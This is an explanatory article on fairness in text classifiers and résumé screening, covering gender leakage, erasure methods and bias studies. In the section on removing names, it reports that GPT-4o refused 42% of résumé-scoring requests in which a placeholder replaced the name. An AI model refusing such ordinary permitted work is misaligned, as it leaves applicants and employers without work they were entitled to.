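The floor holds only for perfect predictions, which real classifiers don't make. Suppose a classifier identifies the job correctly 90% of the time in the 80/20 example, with errors equally common for men and women. Guessing gender from its output is then right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, which is below the 80% floor. A classifier that makes some errors can therefore have a leakage score below the floor and still be useful.

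### The cost of equal selection rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a related limit for decisions. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is yes. If a classifier selects men and women at the same rate, then

error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ the difference between their base rates.

In the 80/20 example, "yes" means that a person has the mostly male job, so the correct answer is yes for 80% of men and 20% of women. A classifier that selects half of the men wrongly rejects at least 30% of men, because 80% should have been selected. If it also selects half of the women, it wrongly accepts at least 30% of women. The two error rates add up to at least 60%, the difference between the base rates. Choosing a different shared rate, such as 70%, changes how the minimum errors are split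 between the groups but doesn't reduce their sum, so at least one group must have an error rate of 30% or more.

The limit gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If an applicant pool contains few women, a classifier can have a high error rate for women and still have high overall accuracy.

Zhao and Gordon also extend the limit to text that still reveals some gender information. The sum of the errors must be at least the base-rate difference minus D, where D measures how much men's and women's texts differ. D is 0 if the texts have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of men and women, the best possible leakage classifier has accuracy (1 + D) / 2, so a given amount of leakage sets a maximum for task accuracy. The table applies this to the 80/20 example. Its last column adds the requirement that men and women with the same job are equally likely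 to be misclassified.

| Accuracy of the best leakage classifier | Maximum task accuracy | Maximum if errors don't depend on gender within a job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% |
| 60% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

Once leakage is below the 80% floor, each further percentage point removed lowers the maximum task accuracy by at least one point. If men and women with the same job must also have the same chance of an error, completely concealing gender makes the classifier no better than guessing.

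These are best cases. A real classifier may do worse, or its errors may already exceed the minimum before any change is made. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on 1994 US census records, predicting whether someone earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so equal selection required the error rates for the two groups to add up to at least 19.7%. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5%, so the theorem alone didn't imply that equal selection would make it less accurate.

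A moderate amount of adversarial training reduced the difference in selection rates from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points and raised the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. The strongest setting reduced the difference by another 0.4 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%. The data were tables of personal information, not texts, but here too the last small reduction in the difference added by far the most error.

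### Leakage among people with the same correct answer

The floor and the limit on errors both come from differences between jobs, and they hold even without leakage among people in the same job. A perfect occupation classifier gives every nurse the same label, so its output can't distinguish male nurses from female ones.

To measure this narrower kind of leakage, a developer tests the leakage classifier separately on each group of texts that share the same correct answer. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because, in a job that is 80% male, guessing "man" for everyone is right 80% of the time without any text. Within that job, the AUROC can still fall to 0.5 and the MCC to 0 while a perfect task prediction remains possible. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about decisions. When base rates differ between demographic groups, a perfect classifier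 can satisfy a requirement for equal error rates but not one for equal selection rates.

A developer can't eliminate both kinds of leakage and keep a useful classifier. In the 80/20 example, a classifier that selects half of each gender with as few errors as possible wrongly selects 30% of all women. These women all have the mostly female job, so the classifier wrongly selects 37.5% of the women in that job and none of the men in it. Its decisions no longer reveal gender overall, but they now reveal it among people in the same job.

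*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves a version of this conflict for a network's internal representations. If gender and the task are correlated, a representation that keeps its linear information about the task can't be free of linear gender information both overall and within each task group. The paper recommends removing only the information within groups. Its method, TC-LEACE, does this without retraining the underlying model and doesn't require the correct answer for a new person. It deliberately leaves the gender information that comes from the task itself, and it doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers. It can still reduce accuracy if the directions it removes overlap with those that carry task information.

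For a résumé screener, leakage within groups is usually the better target, because it measures how much gender information remains beyond what the correct answers require. But it can mislead if those answers are biased. If recruiters demanded more of women, the women they called back are better qualified on average than the men they called back, so some of the differences between their résumés reflect skill.

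### Hospital notes, where the two kinds of words mostly separate

In the MIMIC-III experiment, Minot and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on real text by training classifiers to predict ten common diagnoses and the patient's gender. Removing the first 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the rank-turbulence divergence, cut the gender MCC from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Further removals had less effect, and the MCC reached about 0 when the words behind nearly 80% of the divergence were gone.

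Performance fell much less for the diagnoses. For six of the ten, it did not decline notably until about 80% of the divergence was gone. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the MCC for male patients was 0.48 both before and after the 268 words were removed. A simpler tf-idf classifier gave similar results for a wider range of 123 conditions. Removing half of the divergence had little effect on most of them.

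However, the classifiers for most diagnoses lost between 5% and 40% of their original MCC at the strongest removal, which the paper gives as 70% of the divergence in one place and 80% in another. The models' original scores were also modest, ranging from 0.23 for urinary tract infection to 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. Better models might have relied on more of the deleted words and lost more.

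Removing gendered words eliminated all predictive power for urinary tract infection. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences between the sexes may be the reason, which is plausible because words for anatomy rank high on the list of gendered words. The correlation between diagnosis and gender can't be the whole explanation, because coronary atherosclerosis has a gender gap of about the same size and remained predictable. In the full database, about 20% of women and 10% of men have a urinary tract infection diagnosis, while 21% of women and 31% of men have coronary atherosclerosis. Urinary tract infection also had the lowest MCC before the words were removed, so it had little predictive power to lose.

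Neither the paper nor *Gauge against the machine* (Minot, 2022), a dissertation that includes the same study, gives the number of epochs the gender classifiers trained for on MIMIC-III. Training length mattered a great deal on the small n2c2 collection. MIMIC-III is far larger, so even one epoch would probably have adjusted the classifiers many more times than one epoch on n2c2. That makes the score of 0.2 less doubtful than n2c2's near-zero scores after one epoch, but it is still best treated as a minimum.

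The BERT models' input limit may also make removal look less harmful to accuracy than it is. The models could process at most 512 tokens at a time, and many notes were longer. Deleting words from the start of a long note brings later text within the limit, and that text may contain information about the diagnosis.

Still, the difference between gender and the diagnoses is large, and the vocabulary helps explain it. "She", "husband" and "gentleman" are strong clues to gender and have almost nothing to do with kidney failure. Nine of the ten diagnoses are also only moderately related to gender, with women making up 35% to 47% of the patients, compared with 44% of the whole database. Minot and colleagues caution that their method may not work as well where the two kinds of language are harder to separate. Résumés are such a case, because "forklift" and "pediatric" describe work and are also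 clues to gender.

### How removing gender can destroy job information

*Concept erasure* removes a property such as gender from a network's internal numbers, and many methods do this by deleting whatever a gender classifier relied on. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can also remove information about the task.

A classifier can use job information to predict gender even when the gender information alone is enough to classify everyone correctly. Kumar and colleagues prove this for classifiers trained to maximize the margin between two groups. If a job feature helps to separate the hardest cases, using it widens the margin, so the classifier gives it some weight.

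Suppose two numbers represent each person. The first is +1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer, and the second is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. An ideal gender classifier would use only the second number. If training instead produces weights of 0.6 for job and 0.8 for gender, the classifier still labels everyone correctly, but removing its direction, as the method for debiasing word embeddings does, changes the job number too.

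| Person | Job number before | Job number after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.16 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.12 |
| Female engineer | −1 | −1.12 |
| Male engineer | −1 | −0.16 |

Before the removal, a screener for nurses that used only the job number rated the man and the woman equally. Afterward, it rates the man seven times as high, so the attempt to remove gender has made its ratings depend on gender.

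Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in experiments. They took classifiers trained not to use the unwanted property, so successful removal should have left them unchanged. They then removed one direction after another. In one dataset, the classifiers had to recognise contradictory sentences, and the property to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Accuracy fell to chance whenever contradiction was correlated with these words. On tweets, where the properties were gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

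In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the property to remove was sentence length. The classifier again ended up guessing, and did so sooner when the two were more strongly correlated. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, and task accuracy had just begun to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

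The task classifiers in these tests weren't retrained after the removal, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from unfamiliar input. But the proof also applies to retrained classifiers, because removing enough directions can reduce all the numbers to zero, and retraining can't recover the lost information.

The same paper tested adversarial training. On the sentence pairs, the accuracy of a classifier trained to detect the unwanted property stopped falling at about the rate at which the two labels agreed, which is the leakage floor. Reaching this floor doesn't prove that the removal worked, because a network that still uses the property can score the same as one that doesn't.

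Word lists can remove job-relevant information too. A list based on a gender classifier's weights or SHAP values can include "pediatric" even if pronouns alone would identify everyone's gender. But deleting "pediatric" leaves "neonatal" unchanged, whereas removing a direction from an embedding can change every number in it. A person can also read the list and put "pediatric" back.

### Newer erasure methods

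Several newer methods are explicitly designed to preserve the information the task needs. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) present SPLICE, which removes a property so that linear classifiers can't predict it but leaves the covariance between the network's representations and the correct answers unchanged. They report that SPLICE harms task performance less than earlier methods on *Bias in Bios*.

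This prevents the kind of collapse that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two kinds of leakage. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and the rest are engineers. For a job number to keep its meaning and have the same average for men and women, male nurses need a number four times as high as female nurses, with the reverse pattern among engineers. The average then no longer reveals gender, but differences in the number within each job do.

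Erasure is harder when it must also guard against nonlinear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger warn that changing the numbers in nonlinear ways can damage unrelated information, and in 2025 they described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found that existing methods either left a significant amount of the property in place or lost all the useful information. The more recent *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that its method, which uses no task labels, balances erasure and usefulness better than competing methods, including versions of them that had access to those labels.

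These methods can avoid much of the unnecessary loss of accuracy, especially with newer language models, where Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduces accuracy less. None of them can go below the leakage floor, because it depends on who holds which job and not on the method.

### Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the labels in the data. Zhao and Gordon, for instance, count an error whenever a prediction differs from its label. If the labels record which applicants biased recruiters called back, part of the original accuracy came from reproducing the recruiters' bias, and removing the words is meant to eliminate that part.

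In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each are qualified. The recruiters call back all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified ones, but only 40 of the qualified women. A screener that selects exactly the qualified people makes no real mistakes, but it disagrees with the recruiters about 10 men and 10 women. Those disagreements are recorded as a 10% error rate for each group, and the sum, 20%, is the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's theorem allows for these callback rates.

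The table compares this screener with two others. One copies the recruiters' decisions. The other assesses qualifications without bias but makes random errors on 20% of applicants, as it might if the words "pediatric" and "mechanical" were removed.

| Screener | Agreement with callbacks | Correct about qualifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the recruiters | 100% | 90% |
| Judges qualifications perfectly | 90% | 100% |
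| Judges qualifications with random mistakes | 74% | 80% |

Both alternatives are worse than the copy when measured by callbacks. Only the last column shows which one is an improvement.

The objection is sound, but biased decisions can explain only a limited loss of accuracy. In this example, they affected 10% of the applicants, so a perfectly fair screener would lose only 10 points. The screener for the American résumés was useless once gender was almost hidden, and bias alone could explain that only if callbacks were almost unrelated to merit. The labels in Kumar and colleagues' artificial dataset also involve no prejudice, since they depend only on whether a sentence contains a number word, yet removal still reduced the classifier to guessing. Some of the loss is therefore real damage, but it is harder to say how much when the loss is small, such as two or three points after a moderate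 removal.

The screener's new disagreements with the recruiters are a first clue to why accuracy fell. If the screener mainly lost its ability to copy the recruiters' bias, it should now select more women whom they rejected and reject more men whom they called back. If removing the words did random damage, the screener should make mistakes in both directions for both genders. This check requires no new data, but it isn't conclusive, because the first pattern would also appear if more of the men really were qualified and the lexicon had deleted the words that showed it.

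Recruiters could also rate pairs of résumés that differ only in gender cues, like the male and female versions of applications that Isley and colleagues created. The difference in ratings would indicate how much these cues affect callbacks, and so roughly how much accuracy a screener could gain by copying that bias. This test would not measure any bias against the experience itself, such as a low regard for secretarial work.

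The best evidence would be a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the recruiters, such as a work test marked without names. The company would have to give the test to a random sample of all applicants, including those it rejected, and compare how accurately the screener predicts the results before and after the words are deleted. Later job performance is a weaker substitute because it exists only for people who were hired. If women had to be better than men to be hired, the company would have no performance records for many qualified women.

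## What word removal does to the decisions themselves

An employer who deletes gender-predictive words wants a screener that treats men and women fairly. A developer also has to compare the screener's decisions for men and women, because leakage and task accuracy don't show whether it treats them fairly.

### Two ways to compare outcomes

The simplest comparison is between selection rates. Under the *four-fifths rule* in US federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of harm to the group with the lower rate. This is a rule of thumb, and the number of applicants also matters. The biased recruiters in the earlier example called back 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.67 times the men's, so the recruiters fail the test.

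The true positive rate gap includes only qualified people. The same recruiters called back all 50 qualified men but only 40 of the 50 qualified women, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The two measures can give different results. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified for a job, a screener that selects exactly those 90 people has no true positive rate gap, but its ratio of selection rates is 0.5. As in the 80/20 example, the screener would have to make mistakes to equalize the selection rates.

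### When hiding gender guarantees equal treatment

Perfect concealment among qualified people does guarantee equal true positive rates. Suppose that, after word removal, every possible text x is equally likely to come from a qualified woman and a qualified man:

P(x | woman, qualified) = P(x | man, qualified).

The screener decides from the text alone, so it accepts some set of texts and rejects the rest. The true positive rate for women is the sum of P(x | woman, qualified) over the accepted texts. The rate for men is the same sum with "man" in place of "woman". Each term is the same in both sums, so the two rates are equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues give this proof for people in the same occupation. It holds for any screener, even one trained on very biased decisions, because the proof doesn't depend on how the screener chose which texts to accept.

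If the condition also holds among unqualified people, unqualified men and women are equally likely to be accepted by mistake. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) make the equivalent point about the internal representations of medical imaging models.

Partial removal gives no such guarantee, but it does limit how large the gap can be. Let D again measure how much two sets of texts differ, this time those of qualified men and qualified women. No screener's true positive rate gap can exceed D. With equal numbers of men and women, the best leakage classifier has accuracy (1 + D) / 2, so

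largest possible gap = 2 × accuracy of the best leakage classifier − 1.

An accuracy of 55% allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and an accuracy of 75% allows up to 50. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes related limits on unequal outcomes. A real leakage classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a limit calculated from its score can be too low.

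Below that limit, leakage and the gap can change independently. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified women mention ballet and another 10 mention a sorority, while none of 100 qualified men mentions either. A screener ignores ballet, rejects everyone who mentions a sorority, and accepts everyone else.

| Word deleted | Accuracy of the best leakage classifier | True positive rate gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 10 points |
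| "ballet" | 55% | 10 points |
| "sorority" | 70% | 0 points |

A developer who ranked words by how well they predict gender would delete "ballet" first. This removes most of the gender leakage but doesn't change any decisions. Deleting "sorority" removes much less of it but eliminates the gender gap in decisions.

### How closely leakage and gaps move together

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight ways of training a classifier on the online biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They changed the training, not the text, so leakage here means how accurately a separate neural network could recover gender from the classifier's internal numbers. The gap is an average over the 28 occupations that gives extra weight to large differences. The results below cover five of the eight methods.

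| Training method | Task accuracy | Gap (points) | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Adversarial training, which tries to hide gender | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive training, which mixes men's and women's internal numbers | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| FairBatch, which resamples the training data to even out results | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| Gate, which gives the classifier each person's gender | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100.0% |

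The contrastive method hid gender best but had the widest gap, while Gate, which revealed gender completely, had one of the narrowest gaps and the highest accuracy. Across all the methods, fairness and concealment were only weakly correlated, at −0.22 on the biographies and 0.07 on a set of tweets where the protected attribute was race.

The correlations depend heavily on which methods the researchers included, several of which weren't designed to hide the attribute. They don't show what would happen if a developer applied one method more strongly. None of the methods came close to hiding gender in the biographies either, so the result doesn't contradict the proof. On the tweets, the contrastive method lowered leakage from 88% to 54%, close to chance, and the gap fell from 39 points to 12. Hiding the attribute may have helped, but it wasn't necessary, since FairBatch reduced the gap to 9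 points while leaving leakage at 88%.

*Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about recommender systems. Training models to hide demographic information did make recommendations more alike across groups. But the amount of demographic information left in each model was a poor guide to which model gave the most equal recommendations.

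### Occupations in 397,340 biographies

The original *Bias in Bios* experiment is closer to what an employer would do, because De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted words and trained new classifiers on the remaining text. They gathered 397,340 English biographies from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018. The biographies covered 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Each one opened by stating the person's occupation, and the classifiers had to predict it from the rest, typically a few dozen words. Because the correct answer was the stated occupation rather than a recruiter's opinion, biased callbacks can't explain the gaps.

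The researchers tested three types of model. One was a logistic regression on the words present in each biography, and another used the average of those words' embeddings instead. The most complex was a neural network that processed the words in sequence and assigned each an *attention weight*, which set how much the word contributed to the result. The researchers trained every model on the full text and again on scrubbed text, with the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr" removed.

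On the full text, the word-based logistic regression recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Their share of the correctly recognised surgeons was

(14.6% × 54.5%) / (14.6% × 54.5% + 85.4% × 71%) = 11.6%.

A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would therefore start with a pool where women were even rarer than in the profession. If a second screener with the same two rates and independent errors then filtered that pool, the women's share would fall to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap change as the share of women changed, and found that the imbalance kept growing.

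Some of this came directly from the explicit indicators. When the researchers removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", the word-based model changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies, the embedding model for 12.2% and the neural network for 4.6%. The word-based model had labelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but it labelled them as surgeons once their biographies said "he".

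Scrubbing left accuracy roughly unchanged and narrowed the gaps, although they stayed very large in some occupations. The table gives the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the gap in women's favour. A high value means the classifiers tend to miss whichever gender is rarer in an occupation.

| Model | Full text | Scrubbed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
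| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The table is evidence that the pattern survived scrubbing. Women were still more likely to go unrecognised in mostly male occupations, and men in mostly female ones. These correlations don't measure the size of the gaps, and they would have been the same if scrubbing had cut every gap in half.

The scrubbed text still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues took 21 occupations with enough people of each gender and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each for training. The word-based classifier predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and the neural network 68.2%. Men and women were equally common in every occupation, so knowing the occupation didn't help, and the text must have leaked gender among people with the same occupation. By the formula above, an accuracy of 68.2% allows a gap of 36 points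 or more in an average occupation, but it doesn't show whether a particular classifier has one.

The remaining clues may reflect different specialities within an occupation as well as different ways of writing. The strongest single-word clues were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In every occupation, the occupation network trained on scrubbed text gave more attention to "women" than the one trained on the full text. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the network trained on scrubbed text was using such words as substitutes for the deleted ones.

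Part of the increase may be automatic, because the attention weights in each biography add up to 1 and deleting "she" leaves more for the other words. The network also put some weight on "women" in occupations that had little or no gap, so using a gendered word doesn't always lead to unequal results.

When the researchers gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed text, it placed much more attention on "she" than the ordinary network did. The word never appeared in its training text, but the network started from embeddings pretrained on a huge collection of web text, which already placed "she" near other words about women. If an employer scrubs the training data but lets a few pronouns through in live applications, the network may respond strongly to them.

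### When the training decisions are biased

The biographies can't show what happens when a classifier learns from unfair decisions. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied this with race instead of gender, using nurses' notes from two American hospitals. They removed explicit terms for race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". A combination of two word-based models could still tell Black patients from white ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 in the intensive-care database MIMIC-III and 0.78 at the other hospital. After they removed the 25 words that best predicted each race in MIMIC-III, the AUROC was still 0.73.

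Some of the clues to race were illnesses more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Other clues, such as "bruising", "rash" and "reddened", pointed to white patients, although there is no medical reason for Black patients to have fewer of these problems. Nurses may be missing them on darker skin. Deleting "bruising" from the notes would remove a clue to race, but also discard medical information and make that possible failure of care harder to detect.

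Adam and colleagues then showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said they were guessing in about three-quarters of cases. The researchers conclude that people lack the models' ability to detect race, but their choice of notes makes this comparison unfair. They picked four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model was right on half of the eight clear predictions, no better than the physicians. The survey still gives reason to doubt human review, because a person who can't tell what a word reveals is unlikely to add it to a lexicon.

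To see how bias spreads, the researchers took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and invented a treatment decision. They assigned half the patients in each group a condition that called for treatment, but gave out the treatment unfairly, for instance to 80% of the white patients who needed it and 70% of the Black patients who did. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

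The model learned the bias without any explicit mention of race. A 10-point difference in treatment became a gap of about 3 points in its recommendations, and a 30-point difference became nearly 10. The paper doesn't specify whether those gaps cover all patients or only those with the condition. The model reproduced about a third of the original disparity if they cover only patients with the condition, or about two-thirds if they cover everyone, since only half the patients needed treatment.

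The researchers assigned the condition at random, so the notes contained no information about who needed treatment, and race was the only lasting pattern the model could learn from them. The simulation therefore isolates how bias can pass through redacted text, but a real screener also has useful words to learn from. Adam and colleagues didn't repeat the simulation after deleting the 50 strongest words, so their results don't show how much a longer lexicon would narrow the gap.

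### Screeners that arrive already trained

The classifiers in these experiments learned their task from the experiments' own data. Many newer screeners are *pretrained* language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of other text before an employer uses them. An employer can train such a model further on its own hiring records or just have it score a résumé against a job description.

A pretrained model can have biases that didn't come from the employer's records. A logistic regression trained only on those records has no weight for "netball" if no past applicant mentioned it, but a pretrained model already associates the word with schools, sport and women. Those associations would remain even if the employer deleted every gendered word from its records or corrected every unfair callback. Deleting words from applicants' résumés before the model scores them can still help, because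 the model can't use a word it doesn't receive.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) show in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the associations in a model can be independent of its decisions. Employers therefore need to test the decisions themselves.

Tan and colleagues ran such a test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They made 41 versions of each of 100 basic résumés, for a total of 4,100. One version had no personal interests, and the other 40 included five for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same qualifications, and none contained a name. The models could identify gender very accurately from the full set of interests, but less accurately from some parts of it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the F1 score was only 0.47 when the résumés listed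 only languages. It rose to 0.77 with school and club activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The researchers had a model choose between a résumé with personal interests and the same résumé without them, once in each order. They also had the model score every résumé from 1 to 100, and counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The difference between the most and least successful of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the scoring.

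Ethnicity mattered more than gender. Résumés with typically Chinese male interests did best overall, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates usually did worst. In the scoring test, men's résumés ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In the direct comparisons, men's résumés ranked above women's among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Malay and Indian candidates.

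Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped interests, and 32 volunteers recognised gender almost as well as the models did. The researchers describe their results as a measure of how vulnerable models are to obvious cues, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. Some of the interests could also count as qualifications, so a model that prefers a robotics club captain for an engineering job may be responding to technical experience rather than gender.

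Results by job type suggest that this matters. Chinese men came first in 15 of the 18 models for jobs with a balanced workforce, but in only 4 for mostly female jobs. For ethnicity, the researchers ran a check that changed only the languages listed, and the Chinese version still did best in all four models they tested. They had no comparable test for gender.

Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably help. With explanations, the average difference between the best and worst groups rose to 7.2 points in both tests, though the difference grew for some models and shrank for others.

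### Removing names and telling the model to ignore them

An employer using an existing language model might try telling it to ignore gender instead of editing the résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared this with removing names in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert 60 real, anonymous American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, to the standard Japanese format. They then added the surname Sato and first names from 12 male-female pairs. Five language models rated each version from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as doctor and nurse. The three conditions (names visible, names visible with an instruction to ignore gender, and names removed) required 43,200 requests in total.

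When the names were visible, the same résumé scored 0.162 points higher on average with a woman's name (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and clear in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers instructed the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The preference for women was still 0.137 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In Llama, the difference grew. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better.

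Replacing the names with a placeholder removed almost all of the estimated preference, a drop of 0.135 points. The name was the only difference between the two versions of each résumé, so without it the models received identical texts, and the small differences that remained were random variation in their answers. The experiment shows that these models respond to names and that a placeholder stops them from doing so, but not how they would treat real men and women, whose résumés also differ in their hobbies, wording and careers.

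GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a label for a private person replaced the name, so the researchers had to exclude the model from that part of the analysis. An employer who didn't notice such refusals might lose applicants for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

The preference for women's names is the opposite of the male advantage in Tan and colleagues' scoring test. The two tests used different models, jobs, countries and cues. A first name carries little information about skill, while building computers might suggest some. An employer therefore shouldn't assume which gender a language model favours, or that hiding gender will raise women's scores, since removing the names in the Japanese experiment took away an advantage that women had.

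### When hiding identity hurts the group it should help

Anonymity can also backfire when people make the decisions. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial by the French public employment service. Firms volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive résumés with or without names. The firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

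The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the volunteers were not typical employers. Firms willing to join such a trial may already have been treating minority candidates well, in which case anonymity stopped them from doing so. The other is that recruiters judge a weakness in a résumé less harshly when they know that the candidate belongs to a minority. For example, a recruiter might attribute a spell of unemployment partly to discrimination, but can't do so when the name is hidden.

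The trial concerned minority status and human recruiters, but a classifier can make a similar mistake about gender. In this invented example, a screening classifier learns from 400 applicants, some with a two-year career break.

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women with a break | 30 | 30 |
| Women without a break | 70 | 70 |
| Men with a break | 5 | 60 |
| Men without a break | 95 | 40 |

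Half of the women are qualified whether or not they have a break, but men with a break are less likely to be qualified than men without one. Among all applicants, only 28% of those with a break are qualified, compared with 60% of the others. If a screener without access to gender rejects everyone with a break, it accepts 95% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women. A screener that used gender could ignore the break for women.

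This is consistent with the proof about perfect concealment. The break is itself a proxy for gender, since it is six times as common among qualified women as among qualified men, and deleting it too would close the gap. Word removal becomes risky when it deletes the explanation for a fact but leaves the fact. If a lexicon deletes "maternity" from "maternity leave, 2019–2020", the résumé still shows a year of leave but not the reason for it.

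*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (2025) reviews field experiments and pilot projects in seven countries and finds, with important cautions, that anonymous applications can reduce some of the barriers facing minorities and other disadvantaged groups, so the French result is not the general rule. Employers have more to gain from anonymity if their recruiters discriminate against these groups than if their recruiters already make allowances for them.

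### Controlling the outcomes directly

Because unequal decisions are the problem, a developer can set requirements for the decisions and leave the words in place. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn does this in its search tool for recruiters. An ordinary model scores the candidates, and a separate step then reorders them to meet those requirements.

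The developer first chooses a target share for each gender, such as its share of the people who meet the search criteria. If the target for a group is p, the first k results must contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The simplest version fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

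Suppose the target is 40% women, the best men score 95, 93, 90, 88 and 86, and the best women score 85 and 80. Ranking by score alone would put five men at the top. The method produces this list instead.

| Position | Minimum number of women so far | Candidate chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | woman, 85 |
| 4 | 1 | man, 90 |
| 5 | 2 | woman, 80 |

Geyik and colleagues measure how far a list departs from its target with *skew*, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. A skew of zero means the group has its target share. If men are 40% of qualified candidates but 20% of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4), or about −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3 for this example, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

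In a live experiment, the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no statistically significant change in LinkedIn's business measures. LinkedIn then introduced it for all users of the tool. This is strong evidence that the method can change who appears in search results at a very large scale, but weaker evidence about hiring. The business measures don't measure whether recruiters found better candidates or treated them fairly, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis found that equal shortlists may do little for the diversity of hires.

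Controlling outcomes avoids the main drawback of word removal because the model keeps words such as "pediatric". But it corrects only the totals for each group. If the model marks down everyone who mentions a women's chess club, the women who mention one will still rank below other women. The result also depends on the target. If the target share is based on a pool that already excludes many qualified women, it will preserve that exclusion.

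The other difficulty is that LinkedIn's method requires the gender of every candidate it ranks, which some people won't state and names don't always reveal. FairBatch, one of the methods Shen and colleagues compared, requires gender labels only during training. It narrowed the gap on the biographies from 14.9 to 10.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but unlike re-ranking, it doesn't guarantee any particular result for new applicants.

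The law also limits what an employer can do with this information. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of sex or race. Placing a woman with 85 points above a man with 90 has much the same effect. An employer who used such a ranking to decide whom to interview would take a serious legal risk, although it is less clear that a résumé score counts as a test. LinkedIn's position differs because it supplies a list to recruiters who make their own choices. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 1995 against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men, but it has since accepted preferences that let employers consider each candidate individually.

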